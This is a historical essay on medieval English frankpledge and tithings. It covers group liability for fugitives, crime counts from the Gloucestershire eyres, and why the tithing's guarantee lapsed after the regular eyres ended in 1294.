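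Summerson (1996), in *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton*, sees presentment as part of a system that worked by "publicity and exclusion". Villagers reported a theft or an assault to the hundred court, then to the tourn, then to the county court, and possibly to the eyre. Summerson argues that this repetition made a suspect's name known throughout the county, so that people could arrest him if he tried to come home, although to a modern reader it looks like a way of collecting several fines for one offence. Enrolment in a tithing served the same purpose by separating men with a place in the village from strangers, whom everybody distrusted.

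Maitland thought that lords cared less about the money than about the power the view gave them. Twice a year their villagers had to appear and "tell tales of one another", and no outsider heard what they said. Summerson thinks modern historians have come to agree. The tenants also benefited, because they dealt with their quarrels at home and avoided the sheriff's bailiffs.

Neither the income reading nor the policing reading fits every kind of business. The income reading is stronger for ale, because lords could have used the pillory but kept choosing the fine. The policing reading is stronger for thieves and strangers, because the courts kept hearing those cases though they brought in little or nothing. Enrolment falls between the two. A fine of twelve pence gave a man good reason to join a tithing, but once he joined, the lord could expect only a penny a year from him.

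## Did frankpledge control crime?

A man who joined a tithing to avoid a twelve-penny fine also became liable for a share of the penalty if another member later ran away. Frankpledge relied on members wanting to avoid that penalty, but a man who acted to prevent it bore the whole burden himself and saved only his own small share.

### What one man's effort was worth

Suppose a man in a tithing of eleven (some had more than ten members) killed a neighbour and fled, and the judges at the next eyre fined the other ten half a mark (80 pence), or 8 pence each. If one of the ten could have raised the chance of producing the killer in court by 20 percentage points, by joining a search or watching the house of his sister, this would have saved the tithing an average of 16 pence. His own share of that saving would have been 1.6 pence.

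A labourer in the late thirteenth century earned roughly a penny and a half a day. The search was therefore worth about one day's work to the man who made it, and more than ten days' work to the tithing. If it took three days, he ended up about three pence worse off, although the group as a whole gained more than eleven pence. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because the whole group benefits from the search but each member does best if someone else makes it. The problem was worse where the whole village formed one tithing, since if forty men shared the fine, the same search saved the searcher less than a halfpenny. The searcher might also have died or moved away by the time the judges came, since eyres were about seven years apart.

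Searching could also be dangerous. Summerson describes a night when bandits attacked the house of a woman called Basilia at Westbury in Gloucestershire while her husband was away. When neighbours answered the alarm, the attackers killed one, wounded another and escaped. A labourer with twenty working years left, paid for 250 days a year, could expect to earn about 7,500 pence. Measured against those earnings, a saving of 1.6 pence would have justified a risk of death of no more than about one in 4,700.

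Some people chased killers anyway, often for reasons that had little to do with the fine. At St Briavels, in the Forest of Dean, John Spirewin killed Peter son of Walter in a quarrel over a game of dice. Richard the forester, a royal bailiff, ran after him with many others and caught him with the bloody knife in his hand. In a London case that ORB translates, Robert de Kingestone hit a boy or young man named Adam on the head with an axe, and Adam died the next day. The clerk noted that Robert was in frankpledge in the parish of St Pancras, but it was Adam's mother, Alice, who seized him. She and her neighbours took him to the beadle, an officer of the ward, who let him escape.

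A tithing could do better by acting together. If all ten men searched for a day and raised the chance of producing the killer by 60 percentage points, they saved 48 pence on average, or 4.8 pence each, for a day's work worth a penny and a half. But somebody had to call them out and notice who stayed at home. The chief pledge was the obvious person, and he had more at stake than the others because a missing member could also cost him an amercement at the view. If this was twelve pence, the lowest fine in the Norwich roll, the 20 points from his own search saved him another 2.4 pence, for a total of 4 pence. His neighbours also had reason to join, since they had to live with one another and the jurors could report any man who ignored the hue and cry.

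The courts punished individuals for helping criminals, and a man could not split these penalties with his tithing. Harbouring a felon was a felony, so a man could hang for hiding a relative. Concealing a death could also be very expensive. At Beachampton in Buckinghamshire, two men arrested a woman on suspicion of theft and beat her so badly that she died, and somebody buried her before the coroner had seen the body. The judges at the eyre of 1262 questioned five jurors separately about the case. Two prominent local men then settled the matter by paying twenty marks each, or 3,200 pence, which was 400 times the 8-pence share. These penalties gave villagers strong reasons to avoid being caught helping a fugitive, but much weaker reasons to pursue him.

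### Who fled and who hanged

In the counties where historians have counted, most of the killers whom jurors named had fled. The judges who came to Gloucester in 1221 had to cover nearly eighteen years of crime, because the last eyre there had been in November 1203. Summerson counts about 363 violent deaths in their roll. In about half of them (184), the jurors could not name the killer. The table gives his figures for the named killers who fled or hanged.

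| What happened to the killer | Number |
|---|---|
| Fled, and the county had outlawed him or the judges now ordered it to call his name and do so | 137 |
| Took refuge in a church and swore to leave the kingdom | 25 |
| Hanged, at the eyre or earlier | 27 |

Eleven more had died in prison, had benefit of clergy, or refused to accept a jury's verdict. For every killer who hanged, six had escaped, at least for the time being. The ratio at Oxford in 1241 was much higher, 89 to three, although Cooper's count covers people accused of any crime.

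Maitland, who edited the Gloucestershire roll, thought the criminal law of the time "exceedingly inefficient". Summerson objects that he judged it by hangings alone. Most villages were surrounded by woods and heath, so a killer could be out of reach within minutes. A killer who was identified and outlawed lost his goods and could not safely come home, so Summerson treats outlawry as a partial success and counts only killings by unknown people as clear failures. Even by this more generous test, he finds Maitland's verdict on Gloucestershire before 1221 "broadly correct". Frankpledge also had a narrower purpose than the rest of the system, and a tithing had failed if its man became an outlaw, even if he had been identified.

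Of the 162 people who had fled or left the kingdom, 56 had been in tithings and another 25 in the household of a lord or master who answered for them. Thirty-eight had been in neither, including 18 strangers and 20 men whom villagers had harboured outside frankpledge. The clerks did not record the status of the other 43. Some of these people travelled for their work. The village of Corse reported that Roger the shepherd did not live there but went from place to place, and a county with so many sheep must have had many men like him.

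Tithings nevertheless included some very poor people. Nineteen of the fugitives who belonged to tithings had no goods, so the king could take nothing from them, but he could make their neighbours pay.

None of this shows how often tithings succeeded, because the clerks did not record the tithings of convicted men. If all 27 hanged killers had belonged to tithings, which is unlikely, the tithings would have produced 27 men and lost 56, a success rate of about one in three. Counting members who came to court and were acquitted would raise the figure, and excluding any hanged men who were outsiders would lower it.

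Tithings could do little about many of the killings by unknown people. In the small hundred of Pucklechurch, unidentified raiders caused twelve of the thirteen deaths in two attacks. In Whitstone hundred, criminals came at night to the house of Robert Kari and killed him, his wife and the baby at her breast, then killed all five people in another house. In research cited by Summerson, J. B. Given found cases in Bedfordshire coroners' rolls from the late 1260s of bands attacking several houses in a village one after another. If such men belonged to a tithing at all, it was probably in another district, and nobody there would have to pay unless someone identified them.

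### Smaller tithings and more names

In 1221 some of Gloucestershire's tithings were whole villages, but when the judges returned in 1248, every tithing in the roll was a group under a named head. Summerson thinks officials had tightened the system because the population was growing and villages had too many men for them to watch one another. His counts for the two eyres allow a comparison.

| | 1221 | 1248 |
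|---|---|---|
| Years covered | Nearly 18 | 7 |
| Killings | About 363 | 148 |
| Killings per year | About 20 | About 21 |
| Killings by unknown people | 184 (a half) | 38 (a quarter) |
| Killers who fled and whom the county had outlawed or was now to outlaw | 137 | 111 |
| Such killers per year | About 8 | About 16 |

People killed one another as often as before, but jurors could now name the killer in three out of four cases. Summerson partly credits the regular night watches that villages had to keep from 1233, which would have made it harder for bands of strangers to get in. The shorter interval probably helped too, since a jury in 1221 might have had to remember a killing from 1204. The civil war of 1215–17 had also raised the earlier figures.

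The extra names did not obviously bring more people to court. In 1221 there were about three outlawed or missing killers for every four killings in which the jurors named a suspect, and in 1248 there was one for every killing. These ratios are rough because one killing could have several suspects, but they are not evidence that a tithing of ten held on to its members better than a village had.

The best evidence that tithings reduced violence comes from Berkeley, a hundred with no tithings of any kind in 1248. It had 23 killings, nearly twice as many as the next worst hundred. Summerson infers that matters might have been even worse elsewhere without the reorganisation. But he does not give the population of either hundred, and a larger one would have more killings whatever its tithings were like.

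Northumberland, however, where frankpledge probably never took hold, seems from its rolls of 1256 and 1279 to have had much less crime than Gloucestershire. Summerson attributes the difference to geography and the local economy. Gloucestershire had good roads, extensive woodland and, at Bristol, the second-largest town in England, all of which attracted wanderers. Essex, Surrey and Buckinghamshire, which had tithings, recorded only nine or ten killings a year in the early and middle 1230s, about half the Gloucestershire number. If roads and woods can make that much difference between counties, they could also explain the level of crime in Berkeley.

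### What the clerks did not write down

Court records do not include the thefts that men decided against because the nine others in their tithing would have asked questions. This gap is serious because tithings began as a measure against thieves, yet the Gloucestershire roll of 1221 is almost entirely about killings. A man who stabs somebody over a game of dice is unlikely to think about his tithing, whereas a habitual thief has to hide his thefts from neighbours who see him daily and may be fined because of him. Killings are therefore a hard test for frankpledge, and historians have no comparable count of thefts to use instead.

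Villagers also settled cases among themselves. Robert Basset killed Geoffrey of Sutton and made peace with the family by marrying his son to Geoffrey's daughter and giving the couple a virgate of land (often about thirty acres). The judges still hanged him in 1221. In Durham, Robert son of John of Sleekburn, a suspected cattle thief, compensated the owners on the instructions of the chaplain who heard his confession. That case reached the judges in 1242–3, but similar cases may never have. Muller (2005), in *Social control and the hue and cry in two fourteenth-century villages*, finds that peasants sometimes chose not to raise the hue after an offence.

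Deaths were much harder to hide than thefts. Paul Hyams, whom Lambert quotes, believes that thirteenth-century judges learned of "virtually all unnatural death" and stopped most private settlements. They could check what jurors told them against the coroner's roll. In 1248 the jurors of Eastbourne in Sussex reported that Remigius de Esthalle had drowned himself. The coroner had seen nothing to suggest this, so the judges asked more questions and found that the men of Eastbourne hated Remigius and had hardly let anyone bury him in the cemetery. He had in fact fallen from his horse into the sea. The figures for killings are therefore probably fairly complete, unlike those for theft.

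Although the count of deaths is complete, the records rarely explain why a suspect was missing. The clerk wrote that a man had fled, but seldom whether his neighbours had chased him, failed to notice or helped him get away. Some neighbours had good reason to prefer the fine. Petronilla of Stanway offered the king 40 shillings, or 480 pence, for the life of her servant John the miller, after the jurors found that he had killed another of her servants, and the judges let him leave the kingdom. Her offer was six times the half mark that a whole tithing might owe for a runaway. A man whose brother had killed somebody in a fight would surely have paid 8 pence, his share of a tithing's fine, to see him escape.

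A case from Kiftsgate, in the north of the county, comes close to showing villages making this choice. The jurors reported that Roger of Meon and his brother had killed William son of Henry and fled. The village of Meon refused to say anything about Roger. Admington also kept quiet, and falsely reported that William's widow Hawise, who had accused the brothers, was dead. The judges learned that Roger had been present at the killing but was not guilty of it. Both villages owed amercements for their silence. They seem to have believed Roger innocent and tried to protect him, although the entry does not show whether anyone had considered the risk of amercement beforehand.

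Juries could also spare a neighbour by describing a killing in a brawl as self-defence, so that the killer could get a royal pardon. T. A. Green's research, which Summerson summarises, found that they often did this. A man who expected a pardon had less reason to run. If the court accepted the jury's account, his tithing could produce him without sending him to the gallows, and would not have to pay for his escape.

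Sometimes a village tried to hand over one of its men and could not. The villagers of Edlesborough in Buckinghamshire caught Adam Spregy during a burglary and asked the sheriff three times to take him into the county gaol. The sheriff refused each time, probably because he wanted a bribe, and Adam eventually escaped. A count of fugitives would group him with men whose neighbours had done nothing to catch them.

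Group liability also gave a tithing a reason to keep a member's name out of the case. A tithing owed nothing for a killing blamed on persons unknown or a passing stranger. Summerson thinks that quarrels between villagers lay behind some of the Gloucestershire killings that jurors attributed to unknown criminals. The hundred might still owe the murder fine, but more people shared it. But silence was risky, because each death came before several courts, where a widow, a coroner or a juror from the next village could contradict the villagers.

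### Group liability and the chance to run

Legal theorists often explain collective punishment as delegated enforcement. A ruler who cannot watch individuals fines a group that can, and its members control one another by whatever means they have. On this view, it does not matter whether nine men in a tithing deserve to pay for the tenth, so long as the fine makes them watch him. The theory fits a thirteenth-century king well because he had so few officers of his own.

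Economists have asked why societies that punished whole groups later stopped doing so. In *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law*, Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci (2003) model a clan of *N* people who own everything in common and compensate outsiders from the common stock. The clan's wealth is what it started with, plus what members produce and protect by their effort, minus the compensation it pays for their crimes, and each member receives an equal share. A member gets the full benefit of his own crime but loses only 1/*N* of the compensation, so he commits more crime as the clan grows. He also makes less effort, because he keeps only 1/*N* of what his effort yields. Greater wealth has the same two effects, because a small loss from the common stock matters less to people who already have plenty.

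Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci suggest that communal liability gave way to individual liability partly because groups became larger and richer. Before that, communal liability was manageable because the chief owned or controlled the clan's property and made its decisions, and because people had so little privacy that they could easily watch one another.

Their reasoning about effort applies directly to tithings, and is the same as the arithmetic of the 8-pence share. It also gives a reason to divide a growing village into groups of ten, as Gloucestershire had done by 1248. Their reasoning about crime applies less well. Members of a tithing farmed their own holdings and kept their own crops, and a man who fled lost all his goods to the king. Frankpledge therefore penalised his neighbours without reducing his own penalty, whereas in the clan the others absorb most of the offender's loss. The chief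 pledge also lacked a clan chief's power, since he could not expel a troublesome member at will.

The model also assumes that nobody leaves. A clan member stays and pays his share because he depends on the common stock, but a labourer with no goods could leave his tithing overnight and look for work in the next county. *The Hue and Cry in Thirteenth-Century England* (Duggan, 2019) begins with a case from September 1275 in which Godfrey le Steadman killed Robert Field with an axe and fled. By the time a woman named Maud found the body and raised the hue, Godfrey had gone, and the sheriff received an order to arrest him and two other men. Once a man like Godfrey had fled, his tithing could do little except search, and he no longer had any reason to care what it paid.

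This objection applies more strongly to the hours after a killing than to the years before it. Neighbours could report a man's night-time wandering at the view, or make his life unpleasant until he behaved. But pressure could also push him out, beyond the reach of a court. A Gloucestershire father in 1221 had driven away his son because people suspected the son of theft. Summerson thinks this was what the law expected of an honest man. But if the son belonged to a tithing and jurors later accused him, his father had made it harder for the other members to bring him to court.

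Flight was also a hard choice for anyone with land or a family, and it could end badly. Roger le Vacher, whom a county court had outlawed "a long time ago", reappeared at Happisburgh in Norfolk, where the prior of Wymondham's bailiffs beheaded him. Others did better, such as Peter of Pinchbeck, an outlaw from Lincolnshire who was said to have paid the sheriff of Norfolk one mark to let him stay and to announce that he was a faithful man.

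Fear of outlawry and the hue and cry may have kept some accused men at home for trial, but neither needed tithings to work. Adam Roules took sanctuary at Ludlow in Shropshire and swore to leave the kingdom, but then came back into the county. People raised the hue and arrested him. The judges heard of the case in 1248, around the time the men of Shropshire told them that nobody in the county belonged to a tithing.

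## Why tithings stopped answering for their members

The people of Shropshire arrested Adam Roules in 1248 without tithings, and over the next two and a half centuries the rest of England also gave up the tithing's guarantee. Royal judges stopped routinely fining tithings for missing men when the regular eyres ended in 1294, but villages went on enrolling men and boys for much longer, in parts of Essex until the late sixteenth century. The view of frankpledge still met as a court in 1500, although much of its business no longer involved tithings.

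Historians have attributed the end of tithings' responsibility for their members to causes as different as the Black Death and the rise of justices of the peace. The plague reached England 54 years after the last regular eyre, so it cannot explain any change that had already happened when the regular eyres ended.

### The end of the fine

Edward I suspended the eyres in 1294, when he went to war with France over Gascony. They had already become very long because the judges had to hear *quo warranto* claims and complaints against officials as well as pleas of the crown. The Crown held only a handful of eyres after that, most of them around 1330.

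No other court took over the fine on tithings as part of its regular work. Eyre judges had dealt with absent suspects as well as prisoners, but after 1294 most felony trials took place at gaol deliveries, where visiting royal judges tried the prisoners in a county's gaol. These judges had the accused man in front of them, so they had no reason to ask who should have produced him. The Crown also sent out special commissions, such as those of "trailbaston" from 1305, which punished members of violent gangs and their backers. The court of King's Bench inspected coroners' rolls when it sat in a county, but its visits were irregular.

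Before 1294, the ten remaining members of a tithing might each have owed 8 pence for a runaway. After that, they owed nothing unless an eyre returned. Villagers in 1300 could not have known that the regular visits were over. The 1329 eyre in Northamptonshire was the first there since 1285, so in principle a tithing could still have had to pay for a man who had fled more than forty years earlier, even though most of the people who might have caught him had since died.

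The tithing's liability lapsed when the king stopped holding the eyre, the court that enforced it. The government does not seem to have decided that the liability was unjust or useless. The murder fine had also depended on the eyre, and the king had received little from it since the eyres stopped. Parliament formally abolished that fine in 1340, but no statute abolished the tithing's liability at the same time.

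The Crown was generally willing to make groups pay. From 1334 each village owed a fixed quota of the main tax on movable goods, which its inhabitants had to divide among themselves. British History Online's *Analysis of some medieval tax assessments* gives the average quota in Ongar hundred, in Essex, as 53 shillings, against 68s. 7d. for the county as a whole. Neighbours could easily share out a tax because the collector knew where the village was and what it owed, but to fine a tithing the king needed a court that kept track of missing men.

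### Essex villages that kept counting

The fullest evidence that enrolment continued after the fine ended comes from central and northern Essex, where lords' courts recorded how many men and boys belonged to tithings each year. In *Population aggregates over time*, Poos (1991) used these yearly totals from sixteen communities to follow the population from the late thirteenth century to the sixteenth. According to *A Rural Society after the Black Death*, the book containing this chapter, the figures for some communities continue to the late sixteenth century.

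Much of the information comes from the tithing penny. Where every member paid a penny, a receipt of ten shillings meant 120 males aged twelve or over. The tithing totals covered all resident males of that age, whereas most other medieval records used to estimate population list landholders or taxpayers and so leave out many labourers and grown sons. Poos checked the totals against other local sources and found that nearly all the communities followed the same pattern.

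One of these checks shows that the lists were still in good order a generation after the plague. In 1377 the Crown collected a flat-rate poll tax from almost everyone over fourteen. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *English Medieval Population*, report that Poos compared the returns with tithing evidence from a sample of Essex parishes, and that the comparison supported an earlier estimate that the collectors had missed only about 5 per cent of those liable. Tithing lists that were badly out of date would not have been much use as a check. Both counts could still have missed the same people, especially labourers who moved often.

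Numbers in four of the Essex communities were already falling before the plague, between 1325 and 1348, while the population of England as a whole was recovering from the famine that began in 1315. Broadberry and colleagues suggest that young men may have been moving to London. If they are right, many young men were ignoring Bracton's rule that nobody could leave a tithing at will, and the courts were recording the smaller totals without managing to bring the men back.

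These communities may not be typical. Broadberry and colleagues criticise Gregory Clark's 2007 population estimate for relying heavily on Essex, which was too close to London to represent the whole country. The same records pose a similar problem as evidence for frankpledge. A long series of tithing totals can survive only where the lord's officials kept counting. Places where they stopped in 1320 or 1360 left no such series, so the sixteen communities show how long enrolment could last but not how long it usually did.

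The totals also cannot show what the members did for one another. A steward who recorded that 120 men had paid a penny had a good record of his lord's income without needing to know whether any of them would have searched for a neighbour who had killed someone.

### Chief pledges at Morden

Morden, a small place in Surrey that belonged to Westminster Abbey, had only fifteen people who paid the royal tax of 1332. *Medieval Morden* (Hopkins 2023) collects the names of its chief pledges and their "companion tithingers" between 1467 and 1481. So officials there were still recording who belonged to which tithing more than 130 years after the eyres around 1330, and 118 years after the plague arrived at Easter 1349.

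Joining a tithing still mattered to a man's standing in Morden. Hopkins traced the later careers in local office of 41 men whose date of entry is known. A boy who joined could expect to serve in the manor's offices later, which would have given the court and his family a reason to record his name even though no royal judge would ever ask about it.

Hopkins also lists payments of a "common fine" at Morden from 1473 to 1541. The members of the view paid this jointly to the lord, and despite its name it was not a punishment. Hopkins discusses it in a chapter section on conflict between the abbey and its tenants, so the tenants probably did not always pay it willingly. Morden therefore had named tithings, chief pledges and a common payment at the same time, but there is no sign that the chief pledges had to pay when a member fled from a felony charge.

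### When the payment no longer depended on the count

In many places the common fine became a fixed sum, called the "certain" or *certum*. The tithing penny varied with the number of members, but this sum stayed the same every year, regardless of who came to the view.

Once a lord accepted a fixed yearly sum instead of a penny a head, the villagers had more reason than his steward to make newcomers join a tithing. Suppose a village of forty men had paid a penny each, and the lord then agreed to take 40 pence a year. If eighteen of the men died or left, he would still receive 40 pence instead of 22, and each remaining man would owe nearly twopence. A newcomer who stayed off the list no longer reduced the lord's income, but he left the villagers paying larger shares.

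Fixed payments were cheap to collect and suited a lord whose tenants were moving about, but they were in use long before the plague. The abbot of Ramsey took a fixed two shillings at the view of John Engaine's tenants, although that was an arrangement between two lords and the tenants may still have paid by the head. The Crown's village tax quotas of 1334 were also fixed sums. Before then, assessors had valued each taxpayer's goods, but afterwards, as Hopkins notes, the king's records no longer included what individuals paid. In 1336 the free tenants of Morden together owed 9s. 9d. and the abbey's villeins 13s. 11¼d.

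The named tithings at Morden suggest that a fixed sum did not end enrolment by itself. But it removed the lord's main financial reason for keeping the list accurate, and the fines for being outside a tithing were usually small. Manors adopted fixed sums at different times, which fits the uneven decline of enrolment.

### Plague, movement and the end of serfdom

The Black Death reached the west of England in the autumn of 1348. It spread through Winchester, Oxford and London during the winter and reached Essex in the spring of 1349 (Fisher 1943, *The Black Death in Essex*). Broadberry and colleagues estimate that England's population fell by 46 per cent, from 4.81 million in 1348 to 2.60 million in 1351. Further outbreaks kept numbers down, and by 1450 there were about 1.90 million people.

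A tithing of eleven that lost people at the national rate would have had six members left. If one of them fled and the judges charged the usual half mark, or 80 pence, the other five would have owed 16 pence each instead of 8. A member who raised the chance of producing the fugitive by 20 percentage points would have saved 3.2 pence on average, twice as much as before. Labourers' wages roughly doubled by the end of the century, so this saving would still have been worth about a day's work.

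Losing members should not have made the tithing much worse at its job, even if the fine had still existed. Officials could merge small tithings and add boys as they turned twelve. The Essex communities still produced yearly totals after 1349, though the totals shrank.

Migration harmed the tithings more than deaths did. With so many farms empty and so few workers, a man could leave his village and find an employer or landlord who did not ask where he had come from. His old tithing could not easily find him, and his new neighbours had little reason to report him, because their lord wanted the land farmed.

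The government's response shows that it now gave little thought to using tithings. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level and to stop workers leaving their employers early. Workers had to swear twice a year, before their lords, stewards, bailiffs and village constables, to obey it. The oath resembled a view of frankpledge, but Parliament did not make ten workers answer for one who left. Instead, justices fined the individual offenders.

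Fines on labourers who took illegally high wages went into a fund from which the Crown reimbursed villages that had become too poor to pay their tax quotas, according to British History Online. The justices could fine these labourers individually because employers were willing to name them. Thirteenth-century judges had fined tithings partly because the offender had gone and often owned nothing, whereas a labourer who had just taken a high wage was present and had money.

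Serfdom collapsed too late to have caused the end of the fine. *Power, Community and the Manor Court in Sixteenth-Century English Society* (Gilbert 2022) dates serfdom's effective end to the late fourteenth century. Before that, a lord had good reason to know where his villeins were, because they owed him labour and those who lived elsewhere might have to pay a yearly charge called chevage. As these dues disappeared, the lord had less need for a list of men.

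But enrolment had never depended entirely on serfdom. Norwich put free citizens in its tithings in the 1280s, and the Essex courts were still counting residents in the sixteenth century, when hardly anyone was unfree. The end of serfdom probably weakened enrolment most where lords had valued the list only as a way to keep hold of their villeins.

### Chief pledges become jurors

As ordinary members lost their part in the system, the chief pledges became more important to the court. At Norwich in 1288, the twelve jurors who made accusations already came from among the tithing leaders. By the fifteenth century, jury service was the main duty of the chief pledges, whom many court rolls called "capital pledges".

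Gibbs (2023), in *The Changing Role of Manorial Officers and Manor Courts*, explains that the steward gave such a jury a list of questions at one session, and the jurors investigated and reported at the next. At Little Downham in Cambridgeshire, two jurors, John Deye and Simon Cok, owed amercements in 1410 because they had not come at the appointed time to receive their instructions, and a capital pledge owed one for the same reason the following year. A manual from St Albans Abbey told the capital pledges to inquire among themselves and offered them a clerk if they wanted one. At Horstead in Norfolk in the 1420s, the capital pledges had to measure the depth of the river to see whether it was at its customary level.

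The court could still punish chief pledges, but for different failings. It amerced jurors who concealed an offence or revealed their private discussions. In the thirteenth century, a chief pledge risked an amercement if a member of his tithing was missing. His fifteenth-century successor was more likely to owe one for something that he and his fellow jurors had failed to report. They could do this work without a tithing of ten men, as long as they knew the village well.

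*Procedural Innovation and Institutional Change in Medieval English Manorial Courts* argues that Maitland was substantially right to suspect that presentment by jury also weakened the suitors, the men who owed attendance at court, and strengthened the lord's steward. Once twelve jurors spoke for everyone, the other men who came to the view had little role beyond paying.

The jurors tended to come from the better-off families. George Homans, a sociologist who studied English villages, wrote in 1941 of "an aristocracy of jurymen". Gibbs (2018), in *Manorial Officeholding in Late Medieval and Early Modern England, 1300-1600*, studied three manors, including Horstead and Little Downham, and concluded that holding office helped a village elite keep its position. These men had good reason to keep the court going, because it let them decide whose ditch needed cleaning and whose animals were straying,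 but much less reason to want to be personally liable for the poorest labourers in the village.

This development began before the eyres ended, and nothing suggests that it caused the end of the fine. Its effect came later, when tithings fell apart and nobody needed to repair them, because a view with a competent jury could do its work whether or not the tithings were full.

### Justices of the peace and the statute of 1461

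From the early fourteenth century the Crown appointed local landowners as keepers of the peace, who could take accusations and arrest suspects. In 1361 Parliament gave their successors, the justices of the peace, power to try felonies, and in 1362 it required them to hold sessions four times a year. In Essex they were active even earlier. The records in *Essex Sessions of The Peace 1351, 1377-1379* (Furber, 1953) begin in 1351, two years after the plague reached the county.

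A jury of local men could now accuse a suspect before justices who lived in the county and met every few months. Their great-grandfathers had waited perhaps seven years for an eyre. If the suspect did not appear, the justices could order the sheriff to arrest him, and eventually to have him outlawed. They acted against him and his property, but generally not against his tithing. The tithing's fine had already lapsed, and the new sessions gave the Crown little reason to bring it back.

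The justices did more damage to the sheriff's tourn. Edward IV's first parliament, in 1461, heard complaints that poor and dishonest jurors, and sometimes the sheriff's own servants, were making false accusations at the tourns. Officers then arrested the people named and took money from them before dropping the accusations.

Parliament responded by separating the power to collect accusations from the power to profit from them. Sheriffs could still hold the tourn and collect accusations, but they had to deliver them to the justices of the peace at the next session. The justices decided whether to proceed, as if the accusation had been made before them. A sheriff could no longer arrest anyone or collect a fine on a tourn accusation without the justices' authorisation.

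This gave sheriffs little reason to hold the tourn, since they had to summon everybody and do the paperwork for another court. But they must still have been holding tourns in 1484, when Parliament required tourn jurors to have freehold land worth twenty shillings a year or copyhold (land held by the custom of a manor) worth 26s. 8d.

The king's judges had stopped fining tithings more than 130 years before the 1461 act. The act did not cover lords' own views of frankpledge, and brewers went on paying yearly fines at lords' leets. It has sometimes appeared to mark the end of frankpledge because it reformed the tourn, where sheriffs had originally counted the tithings.

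### Has the decline been exaggerated?

Much of the older writing on villages after the plague described a general breakdown of community. The best-known supporters of this view were the "Toronto School", a group of North American historians led by J. A. Raftis, who worked mainly on the Huntingdonshire estates of Ramsey Abbey. They pointed to more trespass and violence in the court rolls, and to the decline of personal pledging, in which one villager stood surety for another in a particular case. They concluded that villagers had become less cooperative and more selfish.

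Gibbs (2023), in the *Introduction* to a book on manorial officers, sets out the objections to the Toronto historians' account. The extra trespass cases often involved stray animals, and villagers kept more livestock once land was plentiful. Personal pledging may have faded because court procedure no longer called for pledges. The earlier village was also less harmonious than those historians thought. Villagers sometimes divided a common amercement without considering who could afford to pay, so a tithing's fine would have been especially hard on its poorest members.

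Evidence from the Ramsey estates gives some support to the procedural explanation. A man accused in a manor court could once clear himself by finding neighbours to swear that he was telling the truth. By 1320, a generation before the plague, this practice had vanished from the abbey's manors, even in disputes about debt, according to *Procedural Innovation and Institutional Change in Medieval English Manorial Courts*. The reason was a growing preference for juries, not a loss of trust, and the same may be true of the decline of pledging.

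The case against a general decline is strongest for the courts. Gibbs sorted more than 29,000 presentments from five manors, dating from 1310 to the 1640s. Early on, most concerned the rights of the lord or the Crown. Business about shared roads, drains and common land was always important at Horstead and Little Downham. At Cratfield in Suffolk and Fordington in Dorset, it began to rival the older kinds of business from the 1490s. Gibbs concludes that villagers adapted the courts to their own needs as lords lost interest in them.

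The fifth manor, Worfield, shows how little a leet needed tithings. It was in Shropshire, the county whose men had denied having any, yet it had a leet, where jurors and representatives of its townships made the accusations. Gibbs counted 12,505 presentments there from 1327 onwards, the most of any of the five manors.

These findings are evidence against the older view that the manor court and the leet decayed, but they do not show that tithings were still liable for their members. A jury that reported a blocked drain in 1490 and a steward who listed new members were both doing useful work, but neither is evidence that the rest of a tithing would have paid if one member had killed somebody and run away.

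Changes in record-keeping make the decline of enrolment harder to judge. Court rolls often became shorter and less detailed in the fifteenth century, so a clerk may have stopped writing down new members while the court went on swearing them in. Conversely, a clerk might copy the names of chief pledges from the previous year's roll even though nobody had checked the tithings for a decade.

### Which causes mattered most

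The table sets the causes in rough order of date.

| Cause | When it took effect | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lords' ownership of views | Before 1290 | Kept the court and its payments alive, but gave lords little interest in fugitives |
| Chief pledges acting as jurors | By the 1280s in Norwich, later elsewhere | Let the view work without full tithings |
| End of the regular eyres | 1294 | Ended the routine fine for a missing member |
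| Fixed common fines | At different dates on different manors | Removed the lord's reason to count members |
| Black Death and migration | From 1348–9 | Made membership harder to enforce |
| Justices of the peace | From the 1350s and 1360s | Provided another way to pursue suspects, then took over tourn accusations in 1461 |
| Collapse of serfdom | Late fourteenth century | Weakened lords' control over where men lived |

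The end of the eyres was the most important of these causes. It alone directly removed the penalty, and it came before the plague, the powerful justices of the peace and the collapse of serfdom. If Edward I's successors had kept sending judges to every county, tithings in 1400 would still have had to explain their missing men, however many had died in 1349. Even without the plague, tithings would have stopped answering for these men, because no judges came to question them.

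Fixed payments and the jury of chief pledges come next, because they explain why lords and leading villagers let enrolment decline. Choosing between them is hard without knowing when each manor fixed its payment. Lords' ownership of views made this decline possible but cannot explain its timing, since many lords had held views while the eyre was still fining tithings.

The Black Death sped up the loss of members from places where enrolment was already weak. It had much less effect in Essex, where the lists continued. The end of serfdom came later still and probably had a similar effect. The justices of the peace mainly help explain what happened to the tourn and why nobody revived the tithing's fine once it had gone.

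This order would need to change if historians found that judges were already dropping the fine before 1294, or that King's Bench and other royal courts kept collecting it regularly in the fourteenth century. The second finding would matter more because it would move the end of the fine closer to the plague.

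## What outlived the tithing

When the regular eyres ended in 1294, the king's government already had two other ways to make neighbours deal with crime. Every township was supposed to have a constable, and every hundred had to pay for robberies within its borders. Constables gradually took over the chief pledges' policing work, and Parliament did not abolish the office of parish constable until 1964. The hundred's duty to pay developed into compensation for riot damage, which English law still provides. Colonial governments in Massachusetts and Georgia borrowed the tithing's name and parts of its organisation, as did an English reformer planning a settlement in Sierra Leone.

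### Constables and chief pledges

In 1252 Henry III ordered each township to have one or two constables, depending on its size, and each hundred to have a chief constable. The title, from the Latin for "count of the stable", was military, and so was much of the work. A township's constable had to make sure that men kept the weapons they had sworn to keep, and to lead them when the hue and cry was raised.

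Edward I extended these arrangements in 1285 with the Statute of Winchester, which required every man between fifteen and sixty to own arms according to his wealth. A man with land worth fifteen pounds needed a mail coat, a helmet, a lance, a knife and a horse, while poor men needed only knives and other small arms. Two constables in each hundred inspected the weapons twice a year and reported anyone who neglected the night watch or the chase. They also reported countrymen who broke Henry II's old rule about guests by lodging strangers "for whom they will not answer". The statute does not mention tithings, although the king's judges were still fining them.

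The later parish constable is commonly described as the chief pledge under a new name, which was nearly true in some places but not in others. "Tithingman" and, in Kent, "borsholder" became local titles for an officer who did a constable's work, and in the 1580s William Lambarde, a Kentish justice of the peace, wrote one handbook for all of them. Elsewhere the two offices stayed separate. Gibbs found chief pledges on the manor of Horstead from 1395 and constables from 1439, and both were still there in 1628. On the manors of Cratfield and Little Downham, both offices lasted until his records stop in 1649.

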